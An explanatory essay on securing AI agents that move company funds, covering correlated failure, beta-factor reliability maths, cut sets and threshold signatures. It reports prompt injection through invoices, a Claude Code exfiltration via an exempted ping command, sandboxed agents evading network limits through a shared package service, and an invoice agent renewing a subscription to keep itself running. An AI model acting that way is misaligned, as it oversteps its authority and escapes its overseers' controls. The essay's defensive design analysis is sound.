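# Correlated failure across an AI agent, its policy engine and its signing infrastructure

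## What the agent, the policy engine and the signer each do

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and request actions on someone's behalf. Some agents now pay invoices, trade or move company funds without a person approving each transaction. A mistaken or manipulated agent could empty an account, so designers put two other components between the agent and the money. A policy engine checks each requested action against fixed rules and allows or refuses it. A signer holds a private key, or part of one, and produces the digital signature that makes the action valid. The signing infrastructure consists of the signer and the machines, accounts and people that run it.

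This arrangement works only if the parts fail independently. In a correlated failure, several components fail together more often than they would by chance. This usually has a common cause, a single event or weakness that defeats several components at once. For example, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account may be able to both rewrite the policy engine's rules and command the signer.

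### One payment, from request to settlement

For example, a company might use an agent to pay suppliers from a treasury of 10 million dollars. The company's rules allow the agent to pay out at most 50,000 dollars a day, and only to addresses on an approved list. The company keeps the treasury on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and on which nobody can reverse a finalised payment.

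An invoice for 18,000 dollars arrives by email. The agent reads it, compares it with the purchase order and composes a request that specifies the amount, the address, a deadline and a serial number that stops anyone from submitting the same request twice. The policy engine checks that the address is on the approved list, adds 18,000 to what the agent has already spent that day and compares the total with the daily limit of 50,000. If both tests pass, it issues an approval. The signer confirms that the approval belongs to exactly this request and computes a signature from the request and the private key. Nobody can produce the signature without that key, but anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The ledger's computers verify it and move the money.

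*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of the field, divides the same path into six stages. The agent observes, reasons and plans; a policy engine or a person authorises the action; the signer executes it; and the system then verifies that the result matches the intention.

For an ordinary blockchain account, the blockchain's computers verify a payment's signature but don't check whether the payment follows the company's rule. The daily limit exists only in the company's own systems, which apply it before the payment is signed. A signed payment of 10 million dollars to a stranger is therefore as valid as the supplier's 18,000. For this reason, Alqithami describes signing authority as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds the key controls the funds, whereas the issuer of an ordinary software credential can restrict or revoke it.

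### What an attacker gains from each component alone

If an attacker controls only the agent, they can make it request any payment, but the policy engine still refuses payments that are above the limit or to addresses that aren't on the approved list. The company can lose at most 50,000 dollars a day, and the attacker profits only if they also control an approved address, perhaps by posing as a supplier. At 50,000 dollars a day, the treasury would last 200 days, which leaves time for somebody to notice.

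An attacker who controls only the policy engine can remove the limit and add a new address to the list, but holds no key. What the attacker can do next depends on how the components are connected. If the signer accepts only authenticated requests from the agent, the attacker has to wait for the agent to make a mistake, or can block every payment and stop the business. If the policy engine itself forwards the transaction to the signer, the attacker can rewrite it on the way. Alqithami describes the general form of this attack: software between the check and the signature swaps a destination or adds an instruction, and the signer signs a valid transaction that nobody intended. In the survey's remedy, the policy engine and the signer each recompute a digest (a short fingerprint of the transaction), compare it with the digest from the preview, and stop if the two differ.

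Control of the signer is worth far more to an attacker. On an ordinary account, the attacker can sign a single payment of 10 million dollars without involving the agent or the policy engine. Some designs reduce what the attacker can take. If the company has divided the key into shares, one share alone can't produce a signature. If the attacker holds only a session key, which is a temporary key with a spending limit enforced by the account's own code, the loss can't exceed that limit.

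An attacker can empty the treasury through the signer alone or through the agent and the policy engine together, so the three components are not equal barriers.

Attackers can also target administrative credentials, which are not on the payment path. These are the logins and keys that can change rules, software or signers, as distinct from those that request actions. An attacker with an administrator's login to the policy engine controls the policy engine, and also controls the signing service if the same login works there.

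### Autonomous signing in the 2026 survey

Alqithami selected 317 papers, standards and technical documents from 3,270 records. He sorted the ways agents connect to blockchains into five patterns, each giving the agent more authority than the one before.

| Pattern | How it would look in the treasury | Main risk, according to Alqithami |
|---|---|---|
| I. Read-only analytics | The agent reports balances and unpaid invoices | False, stale or biased data |
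| II. Simulation and intent generation | The agent drafts a payment and a person signs it | A person approves a misleading draft |
| III. Delegated execution | The agent pays by itself, within limits in the account's code | Bypass of the policy, or escalation of the agent's role |
| IV. Autonomous signing | The agent's requests reach a signing service with no person in between | Compromise of the key or the agent |
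| V. Multi-agent workflows | Several agents propose, check and execute, and a quorum must agree | Collusion, or capture of the quorum |

The treasury described above belongs to pattern IV, which Alqithami rates as the riskiest for a single agent. The survey recommends separating reasoning from signing. The agent should never hold a long-lived private key in its memory or files, and should instead send requests to a signing service. The two main kinds of service in practice are those where several parties each hold a share of the key and those that keep the whole key in a processor-protected area.

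Alqithami wants the policy engine in this pattern to check amounts against a cap and simulate each transaction on a copy of the ledger to see what it would change. The engine should also compare the request with the agent's past behaviour, looking for new destinations, odd amounts or a sudden rise in frequency. The survey proposes that the engine write its verdict into a Policy Decision Record, which the signer verifies before it releases a signature. Investigators can later use the record to find out why a payment went through.

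All this rests on what Alqithami calls a compromise-expected assumption. Any single component, including the agent, may fail, and safety has to come from independent controls that an attacker would struggle to defeat at the same time. Alqithami then lists three risks. The first is correlated failure, "the most dangerous class", in which an attacker compromises the agent, the policy engine and the signing infrastructure together, or the three "share a common root of trust, credentials, or deployment environment". The second is policy bugs and semantic gaps, where rules are wrong or incomplete, or can be bypassed through unusual transaction data or a contract upgrade. The third is misgeneralisation and goal drift, where an agent that nobody has attacked takes valid but harmful actions because its assumptions no longer hold.

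Alqithami considers failures at this level of authority inevitable, so anyone running such a system in production needs continuous monitoring with alerts, quick ways to revoke authority and replace keys, and a kill switch. The switch must halt signing or freeze the agent's authority at once, without waiting for a vote on the ledger or for colleagues in another time zone.

Alqithami asserts the ranking of the three risks without measuring it. The discussion of autonomous signing includes no count of incidents by cause and no estimate of how often the components fail together, and Alqithami acknowledges elsewhere in the survey that incident data on agent systems are scarce. The ranking can be defended on severity. If the policy has a bug or the agent drifts, the company can still fall back on another component that works, such as a monitor that raises an alarm or a signer that stops. Correlated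 failure removes that fallback too. This argument doesn't show how common correlated failure is, which is a separate empirical question.

### Why designers treat the agent as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several American universities and other organisations, argues against relying on an agent that nobody can fool. It focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page, document or email and the model follows it as an instruction. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the outside material as one stream of tokens, with nothing at the source to separate them. Developers have tried to train models to respect the difference, but persistent attackers have kept getting past the training, as they did with earlier defences for image classifiers.

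The paper's alternative comes from operating systems, which control what a program can touch instead of assuming that it is well behaved. In a forerunner to the paper, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compared making a model that is always helpful and harmless to making software that is. The designer draws a boundary around the trusted computing base, the set of parts whose correct operation the system's security depends on, and keeps the model outside. The trusted computing base includes the policy and a reference monitor that permits or rejects each action. The monitor must see every request (complete mediation), and the agent should have only the permissions its task needs. In the treasury, the policy engine is the reference monitor, and by the same logic the signer also belongs inside the boundary.

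One of the paper's eleven case studies covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly exempted *ping*, a routine network test. Because of that one exemption, instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them to an attacker inside the address lookup that *ping* triggers.

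The paper also gives a reason to build the policy engine from fixed rules rather than a second language model. A model's check is probabilistic, and crafted input can fool it as it fooled the agent. An engineer can inspect fixed rules and test them against a specification.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts the objection that better-trained models stop many attacks, while outside controls cost money and make agents slower and less useful. It replies that a model's behaviour still varies between runs and under adversarial changes to its input, so the model cannot be the only boundary. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a capable enough agent will find the weaknesses in whatever confines it. The paper responds that known escapes exploited incomplete boundaries, and that complete ones are possible in principle, though difficult to build and validate. This is reasonable,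 but it makes security depend on the boundary instead of the agent. The attacks the paper analyses start with the trusted computing base intact, so its argument gives a good reason to take trust away from the agent but no assurance about what happens if the policy engine and the signer fail together.

### Stealing a key and persuading its holder

An attacker can obtain a valid signature by stealing the key or by getting an authorized component to sign with it. Computer scientists call the second case the confused deputy problem.

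The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write.

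*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the confused deputy problem to four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. An agent that reads email easily meets these conditions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a read-only task. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the coordinating agent hands this request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service receiving the call identifies its caller correctly but cannot detect that text in an email caused the call.

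*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the confused deputy and the theft of credentials as separate threats, and they need separate remedies. Hardware that never releases a key prevents its theft, and replacing a stolen key ends the thief's access. Neither measure stops a component from acting on an attacker's request, because the component will use the new key just as it used the old one. Only checking the content of the request can help. The signer can also be a confused deputy. If an attacker controls the agent and the policy engine, they can send the signer a properly approved request for 10 million dollars, and the signer will sign it without the key ever leaving its hardware.

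Sometimes no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, describes an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep working. The rules may allow both the vendor and the amount, but the renewal is a new contract, and nobody assigned the agent to make contracts. A rule that allows payments of up to $50,000 a day to approved addresses would let the renewal through.

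### Three things the components can share

OpenAI's guide suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing the agent can bring about before another independent decision is required. For the treasury, that is $50,000 a day in payments to known suppliers, if the policy engine's decision is independent. Any one of the three kinds of sharing in Alqithami's list can raise the figure to $10 million.

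A **root of trust** is the key, device, account or organisation that other security claims depend on. Suppose the policy engine and the signer each run only software signed with the company's single release key. This check protects both from tampering until someone steals the key. The thief can then install altered versions of both, which will be accepted as genuine.

If one cloud administrator's login can both edit the list of approved addresses and instruct the signing service, an attacker with that password can add an address, lift the limit and request a signature. The attacker may well be able to disable the kill switch with the same login. OpenAI advises companies not to give agents long-lived or shared credentials, and the same reasoning applies to the people who administer the controls.

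**Deployment environment.** Components that share machines, a network or supporting services can be compromised through them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared software package service to exchange messages and get around their network restrictions. A policy engine and a signer on one server cluster also share infrastructure, and whoever administers the cluster can reach both.

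Designers disagree about where to put a decision so that it stays independent. Some divide the key among several parties and use threshold signatures, which require a minimum number of those parties to sign together. Others put the policy check and the key in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor is meant to protect from the rest of the machine, and rely on attestation, the hardware's signed statement about which code is running there. Others enforce the limit in the system that accepts the signature, such as a smart account (a blockchain account whose code decides which signed requests to accept). Some would have a person approve payments through a channel that the agent cannot reach.

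## How one shared cause defeats several controls

Each of these designs relies on at least one control holding when the others fail, so its safety depends on how often the controls fail together. Engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s, mainly for nuclear power stations, which have several pumps or valves for the same job so that one can fail without causing an accident.

In the treasury described so far, an attacker needs to control only the signer to take the $10 million. Suppose the company now requires three signatures on every payment, one each from the agent, the policy engine and the signer, and has the signer check the daily limit and the approved list for itself. An attacker would then have to control all three components.

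### Three independent controls

Suppose also that each control has a 5% chance of compromise in any given year. This figure, like the others for the treasury, is only an illustration. Two events are independent if the chance of both equals the product of their separate chances. If the three controls fail independently, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

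or one year in 8,000. A fourth independent control would make it one year in 160,000. Each new layer divides the risk by 20, so extra layers look like very good value.

If the failures aren't independent, the chance that all three fail is the product of conditional probabilities: the chance that the agent fails, the chance that the policy engine fails given that the agent has, and the chance that the signer fails given that both of the others have. If one password opens all three, the last two factors are close to 1 and the result is close to 0.05, or one year in 20. The risk can therefore be up to 400 times the product of the three separate failure rates. Testing each control by itself won't reveal this, because such tests measure only that control's own 5% failure rate.

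### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), which Fleming co-wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes it as the first model that analysts used for common causes in practical risk studies.

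The model splits a component's total failure probability, Q, into two parts. A fraction of it, beta (β), comes from causes that the component shares with the others in its group. The rest arises separately in each component. The model also assumes that when a shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails. For n components, the chance that all of them fail is then approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ.

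With a beta of 0.2, each control's 5% annual chance of failure consists of 1% from the shared cause and 4% from causes specific to that control. The chance of losing all three in a year is 0.01 + 0.04³, or 0.010064. That is about one year in 100, or about 80 times the chance if the controls failed independently.

| Number of controls | Yearly chance that all fail, if independent | Yearly chance that all fail, with beta at 0.2 |
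|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.0064% |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 1.0003% |

The second control still helps a great deal. A fourth that shares the cause lowers the probability that every control fails by about 0.6%, whereas an independent fourth would lower it by 95%. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of course notes on data-centre reliability, gives a more extreme example. Ten independent components, each with a 1% chance of failure, would all fail together with probability 10⁻²⁰. A beta of only 0.01 raises this to 10⁻⁴.

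Strengthening each control separately achieves just as little. If the company halves each control's own 4% chance of failure, the total falls from 0.010064 to 0.010008. If it instead halves the probability of the shared cause, the total falls to about 0.005.

The model also changes what a company should conclude when it learns that an attacker has compromised the policy engine. If the controls are independent, the chance that the other two have also failed that year is one in 400. With beta at 0.2, it is about one in five. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasons similarly when plant staff make an error that could have affected all the redundant components in a system. Its analysts adjust the probability of common-cause failure, and in its experience this adjustment is often a substantial part of the error's risk significance.

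The model makes the strong assumption that a shared cause defeats every component. In real plants, some shared causes leave part of the group working, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures, which describe the model as reasonably accurate for up to three or four redundant components and too pessimistic beyond that. The multiple Greek letter model extends it with a parameter, gamma, for the chance that a shared cause that defeats two components also defeats a third. With gamma at 0.5, the treasury's figure drops from 0.0101 to about 0.0054, which is still 43 times the figure for independent failures. Similarly, a fourth control that survived half of the shared causes would nearly halve the risk. The 0.6% applies only to a control that the shared cause always defeats.

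The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plant risk models now use the alpha-factor model, according to an Idaho National Laboratory study of possible replacements for it. This model uses the proportions of failure events that disable one component, two components and so on. The Commission has warned that uncertainties in the modelling can still sometimes lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure.

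### Choosing a value for beta

Engineers at a power station can estimate beta by counting failures. Suppose staff always test two pumps together, and their records show eight occasions when one pump failed and one when both did. Two of the ten pump failures were shared, so beta is 0.2. But if the staff had tested the pumps in turn, trying the second only when the first had failed, the estimate would be one shared event out of nine, or about 0.11. The analyst often doesn't know which method a plant used, and assuming the wrong one can by itself change the estimate by a factor of about two.

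A company with one treasury has far fewer failures to count. If three controls each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, it would take almost 70 years to observe ten failures.

Engineers use checklists to estimate beta when they lack data. One that Humphreys proposed in 1987, described by Rausand and Lundteigen, grades a system on eight aspects of its design, operation and environment. A system with the worst grade on every aspect gets a beta of 30%, and one with the best grades gets about 0.1%. Operating procedures carry the most weight, followed by the physical and functional separation of the components. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the units that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the decisions. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that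 the IEC checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary and are not explained.

The treasury's beta of 0.2 is above the whole IEC range. Lower values weaken the result but don't remove it. A beta of 0.05 makes joint failure about 21 times as likely as independence would, and a beta of 0.005 about three times. The shared cause contributes more to joint failure than the separate failures do until beta falls to roughly 0.0025.

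A more serious difficulty is that Fleming's model was for identical components with the same failure rate, whereas an agent, a policy engine and a signer are very different. Analysts sometimes get around this by using the geometric mean of the rates, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider adequate only if the rates are of similar size. Suppose the treasury's yearly chances of compromise are 50% for the agent, 5% for the policy engine and 0.5% for the signer. Their geometric mean is 5%, so a beta of 0.2 again gives about a 1% chance that all three are compromised together. That is impossible, because the chance of all three being compromised can't exceed the signer's 0.5%.

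The checklists still help show what makes beta large. Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the shared property that exposes several components to the root cause. If someone steals a password that all three controls accept, the theft is the root cause and the shared password is the coupling factor. Their examples of coupling factors include shared hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. The shared root of trust, credentials and deployment environment in Alqithami's survey are also coupling factors. A company can make the password harder to steal or require a different one for each control. Running different software on each control is another way to reduce coupling, and experiments on independently written programs have tested how well it works.

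### Cut sets and the shared administrator

A cut set is a set of failures that defeats the whole system if all of them happen, but not if any one of them doesn't. The original treasury had two cut sets: the signer alone, and the agent together with the policy engine. With independent failures at 5% each, its yearly chance of loss was about 5.2%, almost all of it from the signer. The stricter treasury has only one cut set, which consists of the agent, the policy engine and the signer.

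Suppose one administrator account can install software on the agent's machine, rewrite the policy engine's rules and command the signer. An attacker who takes over that account can produce all three signatures. The account is therefore a cut set with one element, so the attacker no longer needs the three-element cut set.

If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over the administrator account in a year, and each control has a 4% chance of failing by itself, the chance of losing the treasury is 0.010064, the same as before. The entire beta of 0.2 comes from that account.

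Changing the number of required signatures wouldn't help. If the company accepted any two of the three, the controls' separate failures would contribute about 0.0047 instead of 0.000064, and the account would still contribute 0.01. If it required four and managed the fourth signer from the same account, the account would still contribute 0.01. Rausand and Lundteigen make the same point about industrial safety systems, where the common-cause term in the model is the same under every voting rule.

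A company that knows about such an account should list it as a separate cut set and leave it out of beta, since including it in both would count the same risk twice. The Commission's procedures use the term "common cause failure" only for dependent failures whose causes the analyst hasn't explicitly modeled. Beta then covers only the shared causes that nobody has identified, such as a code library that all three controls load.

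The procedures also describe computer programs that treat every failure a given cause could produce as having happened, then check whether the system still works. The main step in a dependency audit is to run the same check for each login, machine and supplier.

### Common causes and cascades

An attacker can also reach the three controls one after another. They might trick the agent with a poisoned invoice and find a login for the policy engine's server in the agent's files. On that server they might find the credential the company's staff use to update the signer. In this cascade, each compromised component gives access to the next. With a common cause, the shared account lets the attacker reach each control without compromising another first.

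Correlated failure includes both common-cause events and cascades. The Commission's procedures exclude cascades from common-cause events by requiring that the shared cause not be the failure of another component. Analysts put the links of a cascade directly into the system model instead of using beta. Not everyone draws the boundary in the same place, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that after almost five decades there is still no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure.

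The difference matters because extra controls can protect against a cascade. Suppose the attacker compromises the agent in 5% of years, and each further step succeeds half the time. The annual chance of losing all three controls is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0125, slightly more than in the shared-account example. But a fourth control that required another such step would halve the risk, while a fourth control under the shared account would reduce it by less than 1%. Each step also takes time and may leave traces, so a monitor has a chance to stop the attack before the last control is compromised.

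The two can also combine. An attacker who controls the agent's machine may find an administrator still logged in. If one agent compromise in five leads to the shared account, this route alone contributes 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01 a year. The company could close this route by keeping administrators off that machine, but the account would still be a single point of failure because its password could be stolen in some other way.

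### What changes when the cause is an attacker

Engineers estimate a pump's failure rate from past failures and expect similar pumps in similar conditions to fail about as often in future. The same assumption is much harder to justify for attacks. The treasury's 5% depends partly on how much money it holds, because a larger sum attracts more capable attackers and justifies more effort. The figure can also change overnight if someone publishes a flaw in the signing software. A stable rate may be a fair approximation for crude attacks on many companies at once, such as trying leaked passwords everywhere, but hardly for an attack by someone who has chosen this treasury.

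A rational attacker chooses the cheapest cut set, meaning the cheapest set of components whose compromise defeats the system. Suppose it costs $20,000 to compromise the agent, $200,000 to compromise the policy engine, $1 million to compromise the signer, and $50,000 to compromise the administrator account that manages all three. Defeating the three controls separately would cost $1.22 million, but the attacker can defeat them all through the account for $50,000. A fourth control that costs $500,000 to defeat would raise the cost of the separate route to $1.72 million, but the attacker would still need only $50,000 if the same account managed that control too.

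If a hidden instruction in an invoice has a 5% chance of fooling the agent, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can improve those odds by studying the agent's response to each attempt and adjusting the next.

Finally, an attacker can compromise the controls one at a time over several years. The figure of one year in 8,000 applies to three compromises within the same year, so it is the right yearly risk only if the company finds and removes every intruder before the next year begins. If an attacker can instead keep each control once they have it, the chance of compromise over five years is about 23% for each control and 1.2% for all three, even though the controls are independent. With a clean start every year, the five-year chance for all three would be about 0.06%.

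An attacker who waits can also undermine staggered maintenance, a standard defence against common causes. In an example in the Commission's procedures, staff service three pumps a month apart and test each one a month after its service. They will probably discover a mistake on the first pump before they can repeat it on the third. A company could stagger updates to its three controls in the same way, which would help against an honest mistake. But an attacker who tampers with the updates can make the altered software behave normally until all three controls are running it.

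For these reasons, a company shouldn't read 0.010064 as a forecast. Some comparisons between designs are much more reliable than the numbers. Suppose two designs have the same cut sets, except that one also has the single administrator account as a cut set. Every attack that defeats the design without that cut set also defeats the other, so the design without it is at least as safe against any attacker, whatever the probabilities and costs. For the same reason, an extra control can't make the treasury safer against someone who already has the account that manages that control.

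A list of cut sets can't settle which of two designs is safer when each has a weakness the other lacks. Dividing the signer's key among five parties protects against the theft of a single share, but if all five run the same software, a flaw in that software becomes a new cut set. Whether the company is safer then depends on how hard it is to exploit such a flaw compared with stealing a whole key.

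## The case for splitting signing power among separate parties

In the original treasury, the signer alone was a cut set. Supporters of split signing would remove that cut set by dividing signing power among several parties, so that no machine can sign alone. Alqithami suggests that the parties might include a user's device, the agent's machine, an independent policy service and a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for keys). An attacker who breaks into the agent's machine then gets at most one share. The company can revoke that share or change the quorum (the set of parties that must sign) without moving its money to a new account.

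Suppose the treasury's three parties are the agent's machine, a signing server that the company's infrastructure team runs, and the policy service.

### Dividing a secret number

The older way to split a key is Shamir secret sharing, which relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so that 13 becomes 2. The company picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x. The agent's machine gets the value at x = 1, which is 10. The signing server gets the value at x = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. The policy service gets the value at x = 3, which is 16, or 5 modulo 11.

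Any two of them can recover the key. The agent's machine and the signing server double the first share and subtract the second, which gives 18, or 7 on the clock. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys has exactly one slope that puts the line through that share. To require three shares, the company uses a parabola instead of a line.

BlockSec's *Key Management & Operational Security for Crypto Payments* (2026), a guide from a blockchain security company, points out that signing a payment with this method requires the parties to combine enough shares to rebuild the key in one machine's memory. Whoever controls that machine at that moment has the whole key.

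### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures avoid this step. The parties create the key together. Each party picks a random secret, divides it among all the parties, and adds up the pieces it receives. The key is the sum of the secrets, but nobody ever calculates that sum.

To sign, the parties first convert their shares into parts that add up to the key. Each party multiplies its share by a public number that depends only on who is signing. If the agent's machine and the policy service are signing, and the arithmetic is modulo 11, the agent's machine multiplies its share, 10, by 7 and gets 4. The policy service multiplies its share, 5, by 5 and gets 3. The two parts add up to the key, 7, but neither party reveals its part.

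The next step depends on the type of signature. Bitcoin and Ethereum use ECDSA, in which the signature contains the number

s = k(m + rd).

Here d is the key, m is a fingerprint of the payment, and k comes from the nonce, a secret random number that the signer uses only once. The number r is public and also comes from the nonce. Anyone who learns k can work out d from a published signature, so the parties have to split both the key and the nonce, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) explains.

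The difficult step is multiplying k by d. Suppose the agent's machine holds 2 and the policy service holds 6, so k is 8, and their shares of d are 4 and 3 respectively. Then kd is (2 + 6) × (4 + 3), which expands into four products. The agent's machine can calculate 2 × 4 alone, and the policy service can calculate 6 × 3 alone. The other two products, 2 × 3 and 6 × 4, each combine a secret held by one party with a secret held by the other.

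*New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* describes a procedure that solves this, called multiplicative-to-additive conversion. Two parties each enter a secret number, and each receives a new number. The two new numbers add up to the product of the secrets. For 2 × 3, the agent's machine might receive 10 and the policy service 7, which add up to 17, or 6 on the clock. For 6 × 4, they might receive 3 and 10. Each party then adds up its own numbers. The agent's machine gets 8 + 10 + 3, or 10 on the clock, and the policy service gets 18 + 7 + 10, or 2.

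If m is 3 and r is 4, the agent's machine publishes 2 × 3 + 4 × 10, which is 2 on the clock, and the policy service publishes 6 × 3 + 4 × 2, which is 4. The sum is 6. A single signer with the whole key would get the same result from 8 × (3 + 4 × 7), so the ledger receives an ordinary signature.

The conversion requires the parties to send each other encrypted numbers. Since they don't trust each other, each must also prove that its number lies within a permitted range, without revealing the number. If a proof is missing or badly checked, a dishonest party can choose numbers that expose the other party's secret. Nguyen and colleagues note that the encryption and proofs make the scheme complex and give attackers more to target.

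### How multisig differs

In a multisig account, each signer has a complete key and produces a complete signature, and the account's code (or the ledger's own rules, on Bitcoin) counts the signatures. Anyone can check on the ledger who signed and how many signatures the account requires, but the company usually pays higher fees and needs a ledger transaction to replace a signer. A threshold signature costs the same as an ordinary signature and works on any ledger that accepts the algorithm. The company can also change many of its signing arrangements off the ledger. This is convenient, but if an attacker makes the change, it leaves no public trace.

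Multisig and threshold schemes also fail differently. Multisig signers sign independently, so a flaw in one signer's software normally exposes only that signer's key. In a threshold scheme, the parties exchange messages to produce each signature, and a dishonest party may be able to use those messages to extract the others' key shares. Multisig avoids this attack, but thieves have robbed multisig accounts by getting enough signers to approve a false transaction.

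### The quorum that makes policy binding

Splitting the key doesn't by itself enforce the daily limit. If any two of the treasury's three parties can sign together, the agent's machine and the signing server can pay out $10 million even if the policy service rejects the payment. Alqithami concludes more generally that a policy service is merely advisory whenever the other parties can form a quorum without it.

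To make the policy binding, the company can require the policy service and at least one of the other two parties to take part in every signature. A multisig account with programmable rules can enforce this condition directly. In a threshold scheme, the company can divide the key into four shares, give two to the policy service and one to each of the other parties, and require three to sign. Neither the policy service alone nor the other two parties together can then sign, because each side has only two shares.

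A compromise-expected design should be judged as if an attacker already controls the agent. The table assumes this, keeps the 5% yearly chance of compromise for each of the other parties, and treats their failures as independent. The last column assumes each party is available 99% of the time.

| Who must sign | Yearly chance of theft once the agent is compromised | Share of the time that payments can go through |
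|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | 9.75% | 99.97% |
| The policy service and either other party | 5% | 99.0% |
| All three | 0.25% | 97.0% |

With a two-of-three rule, an attacker who controls one party needs only one more and can choose the easier of the remaining two. If the policy service must sign, the attacker has to defeat that service in particular.

These figures count only parties that the attacker takes over. If the signing server adds its signature to whatever the agent sends, the attacker doesn't need to steal the server's share, because the server is a confused deputy. A two-of-three rule would then give no protection against a compromised agent. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) therefore requires the wallet to validate the authorisation and the exact fingerprint of the transaction before any party signs. It also warns that splitting a key doesn't establish who has the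 legal authority to cause a signature.

### What a stricter quorum costs

Availability is calculated in a similar way. If all three parties must sign, the company can make payments 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.0%, of the time, and can't pay anyone for about 260 hours a year. If any two are enough, payments stop only when at least two parties are down, about two and a half hours a year. If the policy service must sign along with either of the other two, payments are possible 0.99 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.01), or about 99.0%, of the time. They stop for roughly 88 hours a year, nearly all of them because the policy service is down.

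BlockSec advises companies to have at least three signers and to set the threshold below the total. Otherwise, one unreachable signer could lock the funds, and criminals would have a reason to threaten or kidnap any indispensable signer. Alqithami warns that an attacker who can't steal the money may still stop payments by knocking one party offline. A mandatory policy service is exposed to both problems. BlockSec also recommends adding an outside firm as a co-signer to check each transaction, but with a threshold below the total, the company's own signers may be able to approve transactions without it.

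The stricter rules seem acceptable for a treasury that pays suppliers, because a supplier can wait a few hours for payment but a theft can't be reversed. An outage would do more harm when an agent has to sell an asset before its price falls. A company can shorten outages by running a second copy of the policy service with the same key shares, but this gives a thief a second place to steal them from.

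A company that measures only its outages has a perverse incentive to move the three parties closer together. If they all run in one data centre and always go down together, three-of-three signing is available 99% of the time instead of 97%.

### Refreshing the shares

A patient attacker might copy one share this year and another two years later. Share refresh is meant to stop this by having the parties replace their shares at regular intervals, without changing the key or the account's address.

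In the example, the parties agree on a random line that passes through zero, such as y = 5x, and each adds the value at its own position to its share. On the clock, the shares of 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9. The new shares of the agent's machine and the signing server still give 2 × 4 − 1, or 7. An attacker who combines the old share of the agent's machine with the new share of the signing server gets 2 × 10 − 1, which is 8 on the clock instead of 7, and therefore useless. In practice, each party contributes its own random line, so nobody knows the total, and they all delete their old shares.

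Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of copying each share, independently of the others. Under a two-of-three rule without refresh, the attacker has about a 13% chance of copying two shares within five years. A yearly refresh cuts this to about 3.6% and a monthly refresh to about 0.3%, because the attacker must copy both shares between one refresh and the next.

The calculation assumes that the intruder has gone before the refresh. Someone who still controls the machine can read the new share, so the company has to rebuild or replace suspect machines first. Old backups are also a danger, because two shares from the same past period still produce the key. Refresh does not stop an attacker who copies every share on the same afternoon through one administrator's account.

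### Parties that are separate only on paper

The main objection to split signing is that one administrator's account may have access to every key share, because one operator manages all the servers or they all run in one cloud account. ChainIT's designers acknowledge that the benefit of splitting a key depends on the participants' independence and the integrity of their software. Their wallet uses Amazon's protected processor areas, but they leave the number of shares, the threshold and the arrangement of cloud accounts to internal documents, so a customer who reads only the published design can't tell how many administrators an attacker would have to compromise.

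Shared software is harder to notice because parties in different organisations can run the same library. In 2023 two groups of researchers showed how serious sharing a library could be.

In August 2023, the wallet technology company Fireblocks announced BitForge, a set of flaws it had found in the products of more than 15 wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects. The main flaw was in GG18 and GG20, two widely used protocols for threshold ECDSA. Both lacked a proof that each party had built its encryption key properly, so one dishonest party could extract the whole signing key. *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* (Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky, 2023) reports attacks that needed a million signatures, 256, 16 or one, depending on the protocol and implementation.

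Fireblocks had a commercial interest in the announcement because it sells a rival protocol that it says was unaffected, but the flaw is well documented. MITRE's *CVE-2023-33241* (2023), an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, names both protocols as affected. SiliconANGLE's *Fireblocks researchers uncover BitForge vulnerability impacting multiple crypto wallets* (2023) reported that Coinbase, Zengo and Binance had already upgraded their wallets.

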